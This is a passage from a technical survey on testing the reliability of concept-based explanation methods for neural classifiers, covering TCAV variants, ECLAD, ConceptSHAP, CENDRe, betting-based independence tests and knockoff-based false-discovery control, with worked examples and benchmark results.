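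However, the penalty doesn't distinguish an irrelevant concept from a relevant one that is hard to measure. If $u_k \cdot w$ and $\lVert u_k \rVert^2$ are both 1 and $\lambda \sigma_k^2$ is 3, a concept that should have a weight of 1 gets 0.25. Piratla and colleagues intend U-ACE to give near-zero importance to concepts that are rare or missing in the pictures. This also helps explain why its scores changed by only 0.19 between the two photo collections. A shared concept could pass the test just because CLIP or the classifier's activations represent it poorly.

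U-ACE also does not remove a companion that is measured well but missing from the list. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* benchmarks a related method on photographs of birds. This method fits a linear classifier to concept values from ordinary concept vectors. In many cases, even the concepts it ranked as most important were not in the picture, and the paper lists the natural correlation of concepts as one of the causes.

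### Separating the concepts, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to balance the example pictures so that the companion is equally common in the concept and reference sets. Suppose 90 of 100 red bars are horizontal. Keeping the 10 vertical ones and 10 of the horizontal ones, and doing the same for the green bars, leaves a fifth of the pictures. Keeping them all but counting each vertical red bar nine times gives an average about as precise as one from 36 equally weighted pictures. Either way, the vector becomes noisier. Balancing also requires labels for the companion and some pictures in which the concept appears without it.

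Erogullari and colleagues instead correct the vectors afterwards. They put the vectors for all the concepts into the rows of a matrix $V$, each scaled to length one, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \alpha \lVert V V^\top - I \rVert^2$$

The first term keeps each vector representing its own concept. The entries of $VV^\top$ are the cosine similarities between vectors, so the second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is smallest when all the vectors are orthogonal. Users can increase the penalty for selected pairs. On CelebA and on generated images of birds with correlated beaks and tails, the vectors became almost orthogonal within 300 rounds of training, and separated pictures with and without their concepts nearly as well as before.

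Separating the pictures well is weak evidence that concept vectors have the right direction, because a vector that contains a companion concept also separates them well. Orthogonal vectors can also have the wrong directions. With the 90–10 bars, the differences of averages for "red" and "horizontal" are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Changing them to (1, 0) and (0, 1) makes them orthogonal and correct. Keeping "horizontal" as it is and changing "red" to (1, −0.8) also makes them orthogonal, but "red" then has a sensitivity of −0.8.

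Sometimes the correct vectors aren't orthogonal. In the noise-cancelling example, a stronger signal moves the activations along (1, 0) and more brightness moves them along (1, 1), so the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Forcing the brightness vector to be orthogonal to the signal vector would change it to (0, 1), the misleading direction that the support vector machine returned.

Editing the concept in the images avoids using a vector. This is easy when the edit is recolouring a bar but harder with photographs, for which Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates pictures from a compact code and a setting for the concept. They used it either to generate pairs of new pictures that differ only in the concept, or to encode a real picture and regenerate it with the concept reversed. For the 99–1 bars, where the true effect was 0.58, the new pairs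 gave 0.59 and the regenerated pictures gave 0.30. For the 99–50 bars, where the true effect was 0.39, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.04. The new pairs were more accurate, but only the regenerated pictures can be used to explain the model's output for a particular image.

The generator learns from the same correlated data, so it may add a car when someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend two checks. Changing the class should have a large effect, and a dummy concept assigned at random to half of the images should have almost none. On coloured digits, the dummy's effect was 0.003. A failed check suggests that the estimates are substantially wrong, but passing both doesn't prove them right. A randomly assigned dummy isn't correlated with other concepts, so it can't test whether the generator separates a real concept from the things that usually appear with it.

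## Checking methods that find their own concepts

Unlike the methods discussed so far, some methods don't need the tester to name a concept or supply pictures of it. They sort a network's activations into recurring patterns, treat each pattern as a concept, and give each one an importance score. The user gets a numbered list of concepts with scores and example patches, and has to work out what each one represents. To run a shared-concept test on such a method, the tester first has to decide which of its concepts, if any, corresponds to the planted one.

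It is then easy to blame the score for a mistake that happened earlier. Suppose again that every scene contains a dog:

| Result | Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A concept that covers the dogs and little else | high | the method scored the right concept wrongly |
| A concept that covers the dogs and the bamboo behind them | high | the method found the wrong concept, and the score may be correct because bamboo matters |
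| No concept that covers the dogs | none | there is no score to test |

The last row may not be an error, because a network that can do its task without detecting dogs may hardly encode them, leaving the method little to find. Schrouff and colleagues' colour model, for example, hardly encoded orientation.

### How ACE and ECLAD work

ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations) cuts the images of a class into patches at several scales and runs each patch through the network as if it were a whole image. It then clusters the resulting activations and scores each cluster with TCAV, so it has the same problems with signs and sampling noise as TCAV.

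*ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) works with pixels instead of patches. It takes the activation maps of four layers, enlarges them to the size of the image, and stacks them. Each pixel then has a list of numbers that describes how the network encodes that spot and its surroundings. ECLAD clusters these lists, usually into ten groups, and treats each group as a concept. To locate a concept in a new image, it marks the pixels whose lists are closest to that group's centre.

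For the score, ECLAD multiplies each pixel's activations by the gradient of a class output and adds up the products. It averages the result over the concept's pixels, once for images of class $k$ and once for all other images, and subtracts:

$$\mathrm{CS}_c^k = \overline{S}_c^{\,k}(\text{images of class } k) - \overline{S}_c^{\,k}(\text{other images})$$

The concept's importance is its largest contrast for any class, divided by the largest contrast of any concept. Posada-Moreno and colleagues chose the subtraction because they regard a concept that occurs in all classes and always raises the output for $k$ as a bias, not as something that distinguishes the classes.

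This gives many shared concepts a neutral score by design, whether or not the model depends on them. In the earlier two-class model $m = 4s + 5c - 5$, for example, the concept $c$ is in every image. It contributes 5 to the output in both A and B images, so its contrast is 0. The real evidence $s$ contributes 4 in A images and −4 in B images, so its contrast is 8. ECLAD would give $s$ an importance of 1 and $c$ an importance of 0, although removing $c$ makes the model classify every image as B.

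The subtraction helps in the shoe example. ECLAD averages only over places where it finds the concept. Among boxes with a left shoe, the sensitivity is +1 in those to flag and −1 in those that pass, so the contrast is 2. TCAV also counts the boxes without a left shoe and returns its neutral score of 0.5.

### ECLAD's validation, step by step

Posada-Moreno and colleagues generated six sets of simple images, each with 200 images per class. In the set called AB, class A contains a cork-textured letter A and class B contains a green letter B. Every image also has two shared components, a plus sign and a textured background. Because a program drew the images, each component has an exact mask of the pixels it covers.

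They trained five network architectures on the pictures, with 20 random starts each, and ran ECLAD, ACE and ConceptSHAP on the results. They then located every concept in every picture and matched it to the nearest component. For a component $p$ and a concept $c$ in picture $x$, the one-way distance adds up how far each pixel of the component is from the nearest pixel of the concept:

$$\mathrm{dst}_{p,c}(x) = \sum_{i \in p} \min_{j \in c} \lVert i - j \rVert$$

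The full distance adds the same sum in the other direction and averages over the set of pictures $E$:

$$\mathrm{DST}_{p,c} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{x \in E} \big[\mathrm{dst}_{p,c}(x) + \mathrm{dst}_{c,p}(x)\big]$$

If a component covers pixels 1 to 3 of a row, a concept on pixels 2 to 4 has a distance of 2, one on pixels 5 to 7 has a distance of 18, and one on pixels 11 to 13 has a distance of 54. A measure of overlap would give the last two the same value. The difference in distance matters because networks often encode a shape at its edges or beside it. In a dataset for telling C from O, ECLAD found a concept that lies in the gap on the right of the C and touches no pixel of the letter.

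A concept counts as aligned if the nearest component is one that decides the class and the distance is below a threshold. All other concepts are unaligned. Two measures then correspond roughly to the two kinds of error. With $C_a$ for the aligned concepts and $C_u$ for the unaligned ones, representation correctness is

$$\mathrm{RC} = -\frac{1}{|C_a|} \sum_{c \in C_a} \mathrm{DST}_{p_c,c}$$

where $p_c$ is the component matched to $c$. The best value is 0. Importance correctness compares the average size of the scores $I_c$ in the two groups:

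$$\mathrm{IC} = \frac{1}{\max_c |I_c|} \left( \frac{1}{|C_a|} \sum_{c \in C_a} |I_c| - \frac{1}{|C_u|} \sum_{c \in C_u} |I_c| \right)$$

The intended best value is 1. For ACE, $I_c$ is $2 \times \mathrm{TCAV} - 1$, which correctly turns the neutral 0.5 into 0.

Neither measure can replace the plus sign's own score. Suppose a method finds ten concepts and gives a score of 1 to the letter B and the plus sign, and 0 to the other eight, none of which is aligned. The false positive is as large as it can be, but IC is still 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. Now suppose a model only checks whether there is a B, which is enough to solve the task. A perfect method finds both letters and scores B at 1 and everything else, including A, at 0, but its IC is only 0.5. RC also has a flaw, since a method that finds one letter perfectly but misses the other gets 0.

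The steps also include no intervention. Posada-Moreno and colleagues assume that the trained networks use the letters and ignore the rest, and rely on simple pictures and many training runs to make this likely. Yang and Kim checked the same assumption in BAM by removing the objects. Here, a tester could easily redraw each picture without the plus sign. A tester could also use another of the six sets, in which an extra green letter appears in only some pictures and is balanced between the classes, so the networks would have seen pictures with and without it.

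### What the three methods found

Posada-Moreno and colleagues plot their scores without listing them, but describe the results for one ResNet-34 trained on AB:

| Method | Letter A | Letter B | Plus sign | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLAD | found | found | found | B high, plus sign and background near 0 |
| ACE | missed | found | found | wrong for some relevant and some irrelevant concepts |
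| ConceptSHAP | missed | found twice | missed | high for some irrelevant concepts |

ConceptSHAP has no concept for the plus sign here, so it can't fail a test on that sign. Several of ACE's concepts were random patches of the same background.

Across all runs, ECLAD located the deciding components about as well as ACE and better than ConceptSHAP, and it had the highest importance correctness for most combinations of dataset and network. However, the comparison puts ACE at a disadvantage because Posada-Moreno and colleagues calculated its TCAV scores in the pooling layer before the final classification layers. In most of their networks, only one layer follows the pooling layer, so each TCAV run on a logit gives exactly 0 or 1. Rescaling turns this into −1 or 1, so in any single run an irrelevant concept looks as important as the letter. ACE's poor importance correctness may be due more to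 the choice of layer than to its clusters.

The settings also affect which concepts the method finds. On a dataset with several irrelevant symbols, ECLAD with five clusters grouped the X, the plus sign and the asterisk into one concept. With ten clusters it separated them, and with 20 or 50 it began to split the letter B into pieces, which still scored high. When ECLAD used only a late layer, it did not find the plus sign or the asterisk. A tester who looks only at late layers may therefore get no score for the shared concept.

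### Does a Shapley share give a shared concept zero?

ConceptSHAP scores a concept by its contribution to completeness, which measures how much of a model's accuracy one can recover from the concepts alone. For a set of concepts $S$, *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* defines it as

$$\eta(S) = \frac{\text{best accuracy using only } S - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

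To find the best accuracy, the method trains a small network that turns the concept values back into activations, which then go through the rest of the model. The score of concept $i$ among $m$ concepts is its Shapley value:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!} \big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

With two concepts, a concept's score is again the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the other. A concept that adds nothing, alone or in any combination, gets exactly 0, a property called the dummy axiom. A shared concept can be equally common in every class without meeting this condition.

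| Concept | Completeness alone | Other concept alone | Both | ConceptSHAP | Does changing it in the image alter the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value in every image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | depends on the model |
| Left shoe, with right shoe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| Brightness, when the other concept is signal plus brightness | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | no |
| Colour of bars split 90–10, with orientation | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | no |

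The second row is correct. The third is the noise-cancelling example, with a signal of −1 or 1 and a brightness of 0 or 2. Their sum is −1, 1, 1 or 3. A sum of 1 can come from either signal, so the sum alone gives 75% accuracy. Adding the brightness raises this to 100%. Brightness therefore gets a quarter of the credit, although it is unrelated to the label and the model cancels it out.

The last row uses the network that ignored colour in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, and assumes that its layer encodes colour. The small network can learn to guess the orientation from the colour, which is right 90% of the time, and pass the answer on in a form the model reads, even if the model never used colour itself. ConceptSHAP thus measures how informative a concept is about the label, not whether the model uses it. A shared-concept test can't reveal this weakness because its concept is uninformative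 by design.

In practice, a useless concept will not score exactly 0 either, because the small network has to be retrained for different sets of concepts and its accuracy varies a little each time.

The paper's synthetic data would suit a shared-concept test very well. Each of 15 shapes appears in a picture with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. The 15 yes-or-no labels depend on only five of the shapes, sometimes through rules such as "one of these two but not both". The other ten shapes are equally common whatever the labels are.

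However, the published results measure how well methods find concepts, not how well they score them. Each method returned five concepts, and people named the shape that each concept's example patches had in common. They named all five relevant shapes with the paper's method, compared with an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis, 3.8 with plain clustering and 3.0 with ACE. ACE formed 15 clusters and selected five by TCAV score, so it may have found all the relevant shapes but discarded some because of bad scores. To test ConceptSHAP itself, one could ask for 15 concepts and check the shares it gives the ten irrelevant shapes.

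The paper also matches concepts to shapes without masks, by measuring how accurately the strongest response to a concept anywhere in a picture predicts whether the shape is there. This accuracy averaged 0.98 over the five relevant shapes for the paper's method and 0.74 for ACE. This way of matching can't work for a component like the plus sign in AB, which is in every picture, so such a component can only be matched by position.

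### Later versions for time series

Two later methods apply ECLAD's approach to signals such as vibration measurements. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2025), in *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*, changed the score because many concepts in time series affect all classes alike. For a vector $y$ of class outputs, they differentiate

$$g(y) = \lVert y\mathbf{1}^\top - \mathbf{1}y^\top \rVert_2$$

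where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The matrix inside contains the differences between all pairs of outputs, so anything that every output has in common cancels, which solves the main problem with single-logit scores. A positive score means that the concept moves the outputs apart and makes the model more decided. A negative one means that it makes the model less sure.

On signals with one channel, ECLAD-ts and the original ECLAD find the same concepts and differ only in how they score them, so the higher importance correctness of ECLAD-ts must come from its scoring. But Holzapfel and colleagues planted no irrelevant pattern in any of their three synthetic datasets. Their unaligned concepts are those that fit no planted pattern well, so the results don't show how ECLAD-ts would score a concept present in every class.

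ConceptSHAP often failed to produce coherent scores in these experiments because the tasks were so easy that a single concept was enough to solve them. In theory, ten interchangeable concepts each get a share of 0.1, but ConceptSHAP estimates the shares by adding the concepts in random orders, and only the first concept in each order gets any credit. With 20 random orders, a concept that is sufficient by itself has a 12% chance of never coming first and therefore scoring 0.

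The newer method, which Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026), in *CENDRe*, introduced, chooses the number of concepts automatically and can also show them as frequency bands. It calculates a concept's effect on each class output, takes the class with the largest effect, and subtracts the average effect on the other classes. A score near 0 then means that the effect is either tiny or the same for every class. The formulas of the three methods treat a shared concept differently:

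| Effect of the shared concept | Effect on the prediction | ECLAD | ECLAD-ts | CENDRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all class outputs by the same amount | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes every signal towards class A by the same amount | more answers of A | 0 | 0 | not 0 |

In the second row, ECLAD-ts returns 0 because the push raises the model's confidence on signals from A and lowers it on signals from B, and the two effects cancel when the classes are balanced. Only CENDRe would detect the concept in the model $m = 4s + 5c - 5$.

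CENDRe's benchmark also comes closer to a real shared-concept test. In some datasets, the classes differ in one shape, such as a square or a semicircle, and a third shape appears as a distraction. In one version, the third shape is equally common in both classes, so it carries no information about the label, and the networks train on signals with and without it. In the other versions, it is split 40–60 or 60–40 between the classes.

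Holzapfel and colleagues replaced the distance threshold with a softer match. $A_{p,k}$ is the average share of concept $k$'s mask that lies inside component $p$. For signals with one channel and $n$ components, the new measures are

$$\mathrm{sRC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_p \max_k A_{p,k} \qquad \mathrm{sIC} = \frac{\sum_k I_k \max_p A_{p,k}}{\sum_k I_k}$$

The first measures how well the best concept covers each component. The second is roughly the share of all importance that falls on the right places. The table gives the average sRC for three of the tasks, over 33 networks each:

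| Task | CENDRe | ECLAD-ts | MultiVISION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle or nothing | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Square or semicircle | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Triangle or semicircle | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

ECLAD-ts was best at locating the shapes, but CENDRe had the higher sIC. MultiVISION, which clusters stretches of signal that strongly activate certain units, did badly on both. The order was the same with the distracting shapes. The difference may be partly because ECLAD-ts marks a whole square, while the network and CENDRe's mask concentrate on its corners. ECLAD-ts also had an advantage in locating the shapes because its results are for the number of concepts that gave the best sRC.

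A false positive may still go unnoticed in the sIC figures. A network can recognise a class by the absence of a square, so the benchmark also treats that absence as a component, with a mask covering the places without a square. If that mask includes the distracting triangle, as the description suggests, the benchmark counts a high score for the triangle as correctly placed importance. A tester should look up the triangle's own score and check it by deleting the triangle from the signals. An independent comparison would also help, since the inventors of ECLAD, ECLAD-ts and CENDRe each designed the benchmark on which their method performed best.

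### Explanations that fit the data, and explanations built from random concepts

Agreement with the known rules behind a synthetic dataset is also not enough to validate an importance score. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, built a set of pictures with three classes, 16 concepts and six logical rules that determine the class. Their method, FLUENT, is given the concepts instead of searching for them. It predicts which concepts are present and selects the rule that best fits those predictions and the classifier's answer. One ResNet-50 classified 39% of the pictures correctly, but the class implied by the selected rule was correct for 85%. The rules evidently describe the pictures better than the classifier, and Mirhaji and colleagues say the rules are not meant to reconstruct the classifier's decision process.

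The alternative is to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. Kumar and colleagues presented a check on such measures, together with their own measure, SURF, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. The check replaces the concepts in an explanation with random ones, which should lower the explanation's measured faithfulness. Kumar and colleagues report that earlier measures fail this check.

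In a two-unit layer, for example, any two random directions that aren't parallel contain everything needed to recover the activations, so a flexible enough surrogate can reproduce the model perfectly from meaningless concepts. Kumar and colleagues also argue that one must count the errors over all classes. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the explanation implies 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the error is 0 for the top class but 0.3 for each of the other two.

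This check complements the shared-concept test because it evaluates a whole set of concepts at once and needs no planted concept or new model. Unlike a test of one concept's score, it would reveal a faithfulness measure that gives a high score to any set of directions. But it doesn't show that the individual scores are right. The earlier surrogate that reproduced its model with weights of −98 and 99 on two almost irrelevant concepts would score higher than most random ones. Similarly, an explanation of the scene classifier that gave "dog" far too much weight could still be more faithful than a random one if its other concepts were good.

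## Checking a model already in use and finding the cause of a high score

Yang and Kim knew that every scene class contained dogs because they had pasted them in. Someone auditing a finished model can't plant a concept in its training data and usually can't retrain the model, so they look for a concept that already occurs at about the same rate in every class. They then edit images to test whether the model depends on that concept. They compute the score last, because an auditor who sees a high score first may be tempted to treat it as a discovery.

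### Finding candidates by class frequency

Labeling a random sample of images by hand is the most reliable way to measure how common a concept is in each class. With 400 images per class, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points for a rate near 50% and 3.5 points for the difference between two such classes. A sample of this size will usually reveal a ten-point gap but not a three-point gap. The images should come from the training data if possible, since that is where the model could have learned a difference.

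Labelling by hand is too slow for a search through hundreds of concepts. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) automates the search by running the images through CLIP and using a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's activations into many features. A language model names each feature based on the images that activate it most. A feature's concept strength for a class is its average activation over that class's images. In ImageNet, for example, about 75% of the pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater.

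Choi and Lim designed the tool to find uneven concepts like this one, but the auditor needs concepts with similar strengths in all classes. The tool's labels don't identify these. The tool labels a concept a "bias" if the concept is unnecessary for recognising the class and its strength is at least one standard deviation above the average for such concepts in that class. This rule compares different concepts within one class, so a concept that is equally common everywhere could get the label in every class.

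Concept strength also combines how often a concept appears with how strongly it activates the feature. A concept with an activation of 1 in 20% of one class's images and 0.5 in 40% of another's has a strength of 0.2 in both, although it is twice as common in the second class. Counting the images above a threshold avoids this problem, but the counts will contain errors. On six annotated photo collections, Choi and Lim obtained an average F1 score of 0.72, where 1 means every prediction of a concept's presence is right. The average was 0.83 for objects and 0.55 for emotions. Errors that depend on the class are the most harmful. A detector that mistakes bamboo for a fence will overcount fences in bamboo forests, so someone still needs to check the final candidates by hand.

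The best candidate is a concept that appears in roughly half of each class's images, because adding or removing it then produces a kind of image that is already common in that class.

### Editing the concept

The auditor adds the concept to some images, removes it from others, and records the change in each class's probability. The average signed change shows which classes gain or lose probability, and the average absolute change also reveals effects that cancel out across images, as with the shoes. The auditor also records the differences between logits, because a confident model's probabilities barely change even when its logits do.

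Painting over part of a picture can change the output even if the concept doesn't matter. As a control, the auditor paints over an equally large area without the concept and compares the changes. The auditor should also decide beforehand how large an effect has to be to matter, and conclude that the effect is small only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. A non-significant result isn't enough, since a test on ten images will rarely detect an effect.

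The same procedure should include a concept the model clearly needs, such as antlers for recognising deer, because a method that gives every concept a neutral score would otherwise pass.

### Scoring every class, layer and resample

An auditor needs scores for more than one class to tell whether the concept scores high everywhere, and more than one concept vector to tell whether the score is stable. In their melanoma audit, Nicolson and colleagues learned 30 vectors per concept, each with a different random set of reference images. For the neutral value, they used the average score of random vectors in the same layer. An auditor should also draw new concept images for each vector.

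Several layers are necessary because they can disagree. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks for generated shapes, "cross" had a positive influence on a class in one layer and a negative one in another, although the concept classifiers were more than 93% accurate in every layer. In the melanoma classifier, "ruler" scored above neutral in one layer and below it in another. To measure such disagreement, they take the share $q$ of layers in which the score is above neutral and calculate

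$$|2(q - 0.5)|$$

This is 1 if all layers agree on the direction, 0.5 if three out of four do, and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for the generated shapes and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but 23% of the values for the shapes and 14% of those for the ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower.

Nicolson and colleagues also prove that two vectors in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the part of the network between those layers is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly along the concept vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition, so a test at each layer uses a somewhat different version of the concept. Rane and colleagues likewise recommend following a concept's importance through several layers instead of relying on one.

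Checking one concept in ten classes and four layers takes 40 tests. At the usual 5% level, about two will be significant by chance, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. The problem grows with the number of concepts. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) gives an example with 10,000 concepts, of which 100 matter. Even if the tests find all 100, they will also select about 495 of the other 9,900, so 83% of the selected concepts will be false discoveries.

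### Betting on independence

Teneggi and Sulam designed their independence tests to limit such errors. They measure how much of a concept an image contains, usually with a concept vector, and test whether this amount is statistically related to the model's output. They distinguish three null hypotheses, which the tests try to reject:

| Null hypothesis | Example: "stick" and a model's output for "dog" |
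|---|---|
| The output is independent of the concept | the output has the same distribution however much "stick" the photographs contain |
| The output is independent of the concept given the other concepts | among photographs with the same amounts of "tail" and "paws", "stick" makes no difference |
| The concept has no effect for one input | for one photograph, also taking its amount of "stick" into account doesn't change the distribution of outputs |

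For the last hypothesis, Teneggi and Sulam fix the amounts of some concepts at their values in the photograph. They sample plausible activations that have these amounts and run them through the rest of the model. They then repeat this with the amount of "stick" fixed as well, and compare the two sets of outputs.

The tests take the form of a betting game. For the simplest hypothesis, it works as follows:

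1. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. The tester takes two new images. Each has an output and a concept amount, and swapping the two amounts gives a false pairing.
3. Using only earlier images, the bettor chooses a rule for telling true pairings from false ones and decides how much to stake.
4. The tester reveals the true pairing, and the bettor wins or loses money.
5. The game continues with new images until the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms. For a rate of 5%, the bettor needs a wealth of 20.

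*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) gives a simple betting rule. If the bettor expects the output to rise with the concept, they bet that the higher output belongs to the image with more of the concept. In Teneggi and Sulam's version, the payoff $\kappa_t$ in round $t$ can take any value between −1 and 1, depending on how much better the true pairing fits the pattern in earlier images. If the bettor stakes a fraction $v_t$ of the wealth $K_{t-1}$, the new wealth is

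$$K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + v_t \kappa_t)$$

If the output and the concept are independent, both pairings are equally likely, and no betting strategy increases the tester's wealth on average. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the tester can check it after every round and stop at any time.

The test rejects sooner when the relationship is stronger. Suppose the payoff is either 1 or −1. A bettor who wins 75% of the rounds does best by staking half of their wealth each time, and their wealth typically takes about 23 rounds to reach 20. With a win rate of 55%, the best stake is a tenth, and it takes about 600 rounds. Teneggi and Sulam therefore rank concepts by how quickly the test rejects. An ordinary p-value can't provide this ranking because it doesn't measure effect size.

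When they test several concepts, they raise the required wealth to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the selected concepts. With 20 concepts and a rate of 5%, the first selected concept needs a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third 133.

### What the betting tests found

Teneggi and Sulam first tried their tests on artificial data with known relationships. When a variable had no influence, the tests wrongly detected one in at most about 5% of runs, as intended, and they detected stronger influences sooner. But when the conditional test used a linear measure of similarity between data points, it never detected an influence, however strong. A test with an unsuitable measure can therefore make every concept look unimportant.

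They then trained a network to count coloured digits in pictures, with more than 99% accuracy. In the pictures, the number of red threes was unrelated to the numbers of blue twos and purple sevens, but depended on the numbers of green fives and orange threes. The tests correctly showed that the network's predicted number of red threes was independent of blue twos and purple sevens. The conditional test also showed that blue zeros, which affect red threes only through green fives, add no information about red threes once the other counts are known. With only 100 pictures, however, the conditional test ranked the irrelevant blue twos above green fives.

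For pictures with orange threes, the test for one input found green fives important, while GradCAM's heatmaps highlighted only the red threes. The network counts red threes almost perfectly, so painting over a green five would presumably not change its answer. In the causal sense, the heatmaps are therefore right and "green fives" is a false positive, although Teneggi and Sulam consider this result a weakness of heatmaps. The test for one input draws new pictures with a given number of green fives instead of editing the original, and these new pictures also tend to have different numbers of red threes.

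The results on photographs have a similar limitation. They show how well the tests identify an animal's attributes, but a model doesn't have to use all of them, and it may also use the absence of an attribute as evidence. Teneggi and Sulam used animal photographs and eight models that combine images with text. They classified the ten highest-ranked of 20 attributes as important and compared them with a list of the attributes each species has. The average F1 score was 0.65 for the simple test, 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for a linear surrogate. For single bird photographs with human labels of the concepts, the test for one input reached 0.93.

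Later work has cast doubt on the guarantee for conditional tests. To make a false pairing, such a test replaces the concept's amount with one drawn from its distribution given the other concepts. The tester normally has to estimate this distribution. He and Sutherland (2026) explain in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* that a powerful test may detect the errors in the estimate and reject the null hypothesis even if it is true. More data can make this worse. They compared three earlier betting methods on car insurance data shuffled to make the null hypothesis true, and two of them rejected it almost every time. Their own method rarely did, but it has no exact guarantee either, since no conditional test can be both valid and useful without further assumptions. They didn't examine Teneggi and Sulam's test, but it depends on the same kind of estimate.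 The simple test doesn't have this problem because it only swaps values between images.

### Which hypothesis a shared concept should satisfy

A concept that is equally common in every class is independent of the label, but the tests use the model's output, which also varies within a class. If dogs usually appear in sunny pictures and sunshine makes the model more confident, the output is related to dogs even though the model doesn't use them. The hypotheses can therefore give different answers for the same concept:

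| Concept | Is the output independent of it? | Also given the listed concepts? | Does editing it change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused and unrelated to all other concepts | yes | yes | no |
| Unused, but accompanies a listed concept that the model uses | no | yes | no |
| Unused, but accompanies an unlisted concept that the model uses | no | no | no |
| Brightness that the model cancels out, with "signal plus brightness" listed | yes | no | no |
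| Left shoe, with right shoe listed | yes | no | yes |
| Present in every image | yes | yes | unknown |

An unused shared concept should satisfy the simple hypothesis if it is unrelated to everything the model uses. It should satisfy the conditional hypothesis if the list includes the concepts that occur with it and contains no mixtures like "signal plus brightness". Neither hypothesis matches the editing results in every row.

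A concept that never varies can't fail either test. Every image contains the same amount of it, so swapping the amounts between two images changes nothing, the payoff is always 0, and the wealth stays at 1. Yang and Kim's dog would therefore pass both tests, whatever effect it had on the model's output.

Independence also differs from zero sensitivity, even in a linear model, where zero sensitivity means that the concept vector is at right angles to the weights. Teneggi and Sulam prove that neither property guarantees the other. Suppose the activations are points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, the output is the first coordinate and the concept amount is the second. The two directions are at right angles, but an output of 0.9 limits the concept amount to between −0.44 and 0.44, so the output and the concept amount aren't independent. In the noise-cancelling example, the output $x_1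 - x_2 = s$ is independent of the brightness $x_2 = d$, but the weights (1, −1) and the concept vector (0, 1) aren't at right angles. (The proof requires at least three dimensions because it keeps all activations at length one. Without that restriction, two are enough.) A disagreement between TCAV and a betting test therefore doesn't mean that either program has a bug.

If the concept amounts come from a vector that also represents a companion concept, the test will evaluate the mixture of the two. Human labels avoid this problem.

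Despite these limits, a conditional test can be a useful cross-check on a long list of importance scores. Rane and colleagues took the five concepts that their method ICON ranked highest in one model and the five that a linear probe ranked highest, eight distinct concepts in all. They tested whether the model's output depended on each one, given age and the other seven. The dependence was significant for only three, which were the top three in ICON's ranking after age.

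### Knockoff concepts

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, control false discoveries by comparing each concept with a knockoff, an artificial variable that is related to the other concepts in the same way as the original. A program generates the knockoffs without using the class labels, so they cannot add any information about the class beyond what the real concepts provide.

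Xu and colleagues fit a linear model that predicts the class from the real concepts and their knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to 0. They then compare the size of each concept's weight $b_j$ with that of its knockoff, $\tilde b_j$:

$$W_j = |b_j| - |\tilde b_j|$$

For an unimportant concept, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative values indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. To keep the false discovery rate below $q$, they select all concepts with $W_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest positive threshold for which

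$$\frac{1 + \text{number of concepts with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of concepts with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

Suppose 12 concepts have a value of at least 0.3 and none has a value of −0.3 or less. The ratio is 1/12, or 8%, so a threshold of 0.3 is acceptable for $q = 10\%$. If one concept had a value of −0.3 or less, the ratio would be 2/12, or 17%, and the threshold would have to be higher. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method can never select fewer than ten concepts at $q = 10\%$, so an auditor with a list of eight can't use it at this level.

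Xu and colleagues tested the method on portraits with artificial labels that depended on a few known concepts. Knockoffs kept the false discovery rate below 10%, while selecting all concepts with non-zero weights usually didn't. They also ran what amounts to a shared-concept test on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to recognise the digit. The method selected more than 80% of the concepts that a network had learned from the pictures, including colour and brightness, which Xu and colleagues considered irrelevant. They attribute this to nearly every learned concept being slightly related to the label. Under the method's guarantee, selecting a concept with any non-zero weight counts as a true discovery, however small the weight. When they retrained the network with a penalty that favours a smaller number of useful concepts, the method no longer selected colour and brightness.

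Retraining isn't an option for a model already in use. The published method also explains the true labels, so an auditor would have to replace them with the model's outputs. Even then, a linear model would miss the left shoe and give weight to a suppressor.

### From symptom to cause

If a concept's score is high but editing shows that the model does not use the concept, the pattern of scores usually indicates the cause. TCAV scores near 0 also count as high here.

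| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
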